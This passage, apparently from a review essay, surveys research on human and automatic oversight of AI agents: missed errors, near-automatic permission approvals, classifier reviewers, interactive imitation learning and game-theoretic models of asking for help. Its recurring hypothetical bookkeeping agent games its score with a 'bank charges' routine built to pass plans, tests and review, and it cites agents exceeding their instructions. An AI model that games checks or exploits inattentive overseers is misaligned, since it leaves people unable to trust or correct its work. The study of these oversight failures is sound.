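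The developers talked most about the fourth form, review afterwards. One read every line of code that other people's work depended on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was slow because they had not written the code themselves, and because each correction could change other parts, so they had to check everything again. Many therefore used shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
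- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the results for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know well, and one developer felt more confident when two agents agreed.

The bookkeeping agent's "bank charges" routine could pass all four. Its plan would describe it as reconciling deposits, the count of unmatched lines would be zero, and the entries would be small and ordinary.

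Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and the interviews took place in the summer of 2025. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they saw little need for live monitoring. People have more reason to watch an agent that changes its methods during a long session.

### Finding errors in an agent's record

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors people miss, which interviews can't show. Their paper, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, used a web browser and recorded its steps with screenshots.

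In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task produced a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it guessed. Three participants noticed the guess, but none of them got the correct answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the record. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. The flowchart may also have contributed, because it mainly shows the agent's process, and participants who accepted wrong answers often said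 the process had looked reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, and linked each item to the evidence for it. Each participant judged four answers with the new interface and four with the ordinary record, and half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% without it. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 seconds with the ordinary record.

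Going by the published averages, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident with the new interface (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). The study was small, and the researchers wrote the annotations by hand. Still, participants missed nearly half of the errors even though they knew their only job was to judge the answers and had about five minutes for each.

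### Approving almost every request

Users spend far less than five minutes on a permission request. They approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

Reviewers who approve nearly every request may still be paying attention, because if 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. To measure attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

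Anthropic ran this study to support making the classifier the default. The testers were not risking their own files, so they may have been less careful than usual. The fall within a session is harder to explain by low stakes, because the testers had just as little at risk at the start.

People do much better when bad requests are common. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of the actions that overreached. A tester who sees one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones has much less reason to stay alert.

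Yan also tested whether people could save effort by setting rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut requests from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

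Requests also often leave out what a person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request did not make the effect clear. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the file contains.

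Automatic reviewers can take over much of this work. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox. The other 720 would each have required a person's approval, which would take three hours at 15 seconds each. A second agent reviewed them instead and approved 713. After four of the seven refusals, the coding agent found a safer way to continue, so only three cases reached a person.

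These reviewers make mistakes too. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of these cases, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves. Trębacz and colleagues say that their reviewer never sees what an agent does inside the sandbox, which is where the bookkeeping agent would learn its routine.

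### Corrections that become training data

An agent can also save its overseer time by asking for help only when necessary. Robotics researchers have worked on this since before language models, in a field called interactive imitation learning, where a person's corrections become training data.

A robot trained only on demonstrations makes small mistakes that take it into situations the demonstrator never encountered, where it makes more mistakes. If it errs with probability ε at each step, its total loss over T steps can grow in proportion to εT². DAgger, which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced in 2011, addresses this in a loop. The robot acts, an expert labels each situation it reached with the action she would have taken, and the developer retrains the policy with these labels added to the data. If the expert can easily recover from a single mistake, the loss grows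 only in proportion to εT. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, εT² is 100 and εT is 1.

Labelling every situation is tedious, so later methods require less of it. In HG-DAgger (2019), a person watches the robot and takes over when she sees trouble, and only her corrections become new data. But she has to watch constantly, which the interviewed developers rarely did. In SafeDAgger, a second network predicts when the robot's action will differ too much from the expert's, and the expert then takes control. ThriftyDAgger (2021) brings in a person when a situation is unfamiliar or success looks unlikely, and sets its thresholds to fit a budget for human help.

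All of these methods retrain the weights, so they produce a new checkpoint to test, which doesn't happen when an agent learns from a correction in its context window.

### Robots that ask when several actions fit

KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues presented in 2023, deals with ambiguous instructions. If someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, the robot should ask which one they mean.

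In KnowNo, a language model lists possible next actions and gives each a probability. KnowNo keeps every action above a threshold, which it sets by conformal prediction on earlier examples. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person for help. For example, with a threshold of 30% and probabilities of 55% for the plastic bowl, 35% for the metal bowl and 10% for doing nothing, the robot asks because two actions remain. If the new case resembles the earlier examples, the person can set how often the right action will be among those that remain.

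A method that relies on the agent's uncertainty can't help when the agent is confidently wrong, and a skill learned a minute ago may not resemble the examples used to set the threshold for asking. A household robot that has seen one red cup go on a shelf should ask about a white plate, since several rules fit that demonstration. But if its earlier training leads it to give "whatever is nearest" a 90% probability, only one action passes the threshold, and the robot moves the plate without asking.

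### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) treats asking for help as a game between an agent and a person. At each step, a fixed policy proposes an action. The agent chooses "play" (act alone) or "ask", and at the same time the person chooses "trust" or "oversee". If the agent asks and the person oversees, she can replace the action or shut the agent down. Otherwise the proposed action goes ahead, so she can't stop an agent that chooses to play.

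Their main result requires the game to be a Markov potential game. In such a game, each side's expected total reward V consists of a shared part Φ and a part that its own choices don't affect:

V_AI = Φ(π_AI, π_H) + U_AI(π_H)

V_H = Φ(π_AI, π_H) + U_H(π_AI)

Here π_AI and π_H are the policies of the agent and the person. Suppose the agent switches from asking to playing in one situation and does at least as well as before. The switch does not change U_AI, so Φ can't have fallen. The second condition is the ask-burden assumption that the switch does not reduce U_H, which rules out a person who benefits simply from being asked. V_H then can't have fallen either. Under these two conditions, extra independence that benefits the agent does not harm the person.

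The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two sides the same reward, with a penalty for each unsafe action and small costs for asking and overseeing. In one of the paper's experiments, the penalty is 50 and the costs are 0.1 each. If oversight always prevents the unsafe action, a joint check is worth its cost when the immediate risk exceeds

0.2 / 50 = 0.4%.

If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, this break-even point rises to 2.9%. Each question becomes less useful as an inattentive reviewer has to answer more of them.

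Overman and Bayati prove that if some pair of policies for the agent and the person avoids all unsafe actions, one such pair does so with the least oversight, and neither side can reduce that oversight alone without giving up safety. But the same rewards also allow a bad outcome in which the agent never asks and the person never oversees. Neither gains by changing policy alone, so the rewards do not guarantee that training will find the safe pair.

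It generally did in the experiment. The researchers built 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as email or a smart lock, and trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one for each side. The results below are averages over ten runs on 30 scenarios kept out of training.

| Type of step | Agent asks | "Person" oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Risky | 99.4% | 99.8% |

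In at least one run, the agent still asked for oversight at 19.3% of safe steps. A language model, which never got tired, stood in for the human reviewer, and joint oversight at a risky step always prevented the violation. The researchers had also chosen beforehand which steps counted as risky and penalised mistakes there. An agent that learns a new skill after release may reach risky steps that nobody has penalised. The proofs also assume that the policy proposing the actions stays fixed.

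### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that prolonged use of agents damages people's ability to oversee them. An overseer needs attention, knowledge of the work and an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing. When the agent does the work, she practises less and follows it less closely, so she is least prepared when something unusual happens. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in automated industry as an irony of automation.

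The paper also describes a feedback loop in which a tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads well, the developer trains on her approval, and the next model produces plans that are even easier to approve. An agent that learns from approvals in its context window or memory could go through the same loop in one afternoon.

The evidence is much better for lapses of attention than for lasting loss of skill. Anthropic's testers became less careful within a single session, but that study did not follow anyone for months. Mitchell and colleagues cite, as initial evidence, a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less brain connectivity, but writing an essay is a different task from overseeing an agent. They also rely on developers' own accounts, including interviews by Dhanorkar, Passi and colleagues. Those developers described feeling distant from code they had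 not written, but nobody tested their skills over time. Long-term decline is plausible, but these studies do not measure how large or how common it is among people who oversee agents.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. Users do show some signs of adapting. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often when something seems wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* calls the increase in interruptions small, and neither article shows whether these users catch more errors.

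Mitchell and colleagues consider better explanations and logs necessary, but point out that explanations can also increase misplaced trust. The experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues supports this point, since its improved interface made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. This gives reason to doubt the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem.

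A third objection is that better-aligned agents will need less oversight. The reply is that nobody has yet shown agents can do without it, and that agents trained on people's preferences learn the mistakes of tired raters. This reply is a good argument against using approvals as the only training signal, but it doesn't show that every method of alignment will fail.

The paper's remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and having people write down their own decision before they see the agent's. Employers can also plant known errors and measure how many each reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20 planted errors, her estimated detection rate is 75%, although with so few errors the true rate could be from about 51% to 91%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could misuse these records to judge staff.

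### Where human decisions add most

In an hour, a reviewer can check ten stored skills or work on the reward, which affects every skill the agent will learn from it. If the bookkeeper's accounting program scored each attempt against a few deposits she had split by hand, instead of counting unmatched lines, the "bank charges" routine would no longer earn a perfect score, and she would not have to look for it in note after note.

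Choosing demonstrations carefully has a similar effect, because one good example can prevent a mistake that would otherwise recur in every new scene. The teacher also knows her own kitchen or office, which a general-purpose human or automatic reviewer may not.

Rules about what the agent may store reduce how much people have to review. If 30 of the 40 skills an agent learns each day are workarounds for a single job, the harness can delete them when the session ends. The reviewer can then read the remaining ten in an hour and still have time to test some.

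Consent is most useful for actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI lets its own coding agent take everyday low-risk actions without review but stops higher-risk ones for review. People also seem to use more judgement on larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual requests, though some of those rejections are probably matters of taste.

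*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A bookkeeper who rejects a single "bank charges" entry could then also forbid the routine that produced it. The paper also advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the person may have been tired. The harness for an agent that learns within a session should therefore record an approval as permission for that action only, unless the person explicitly makes it a rule.
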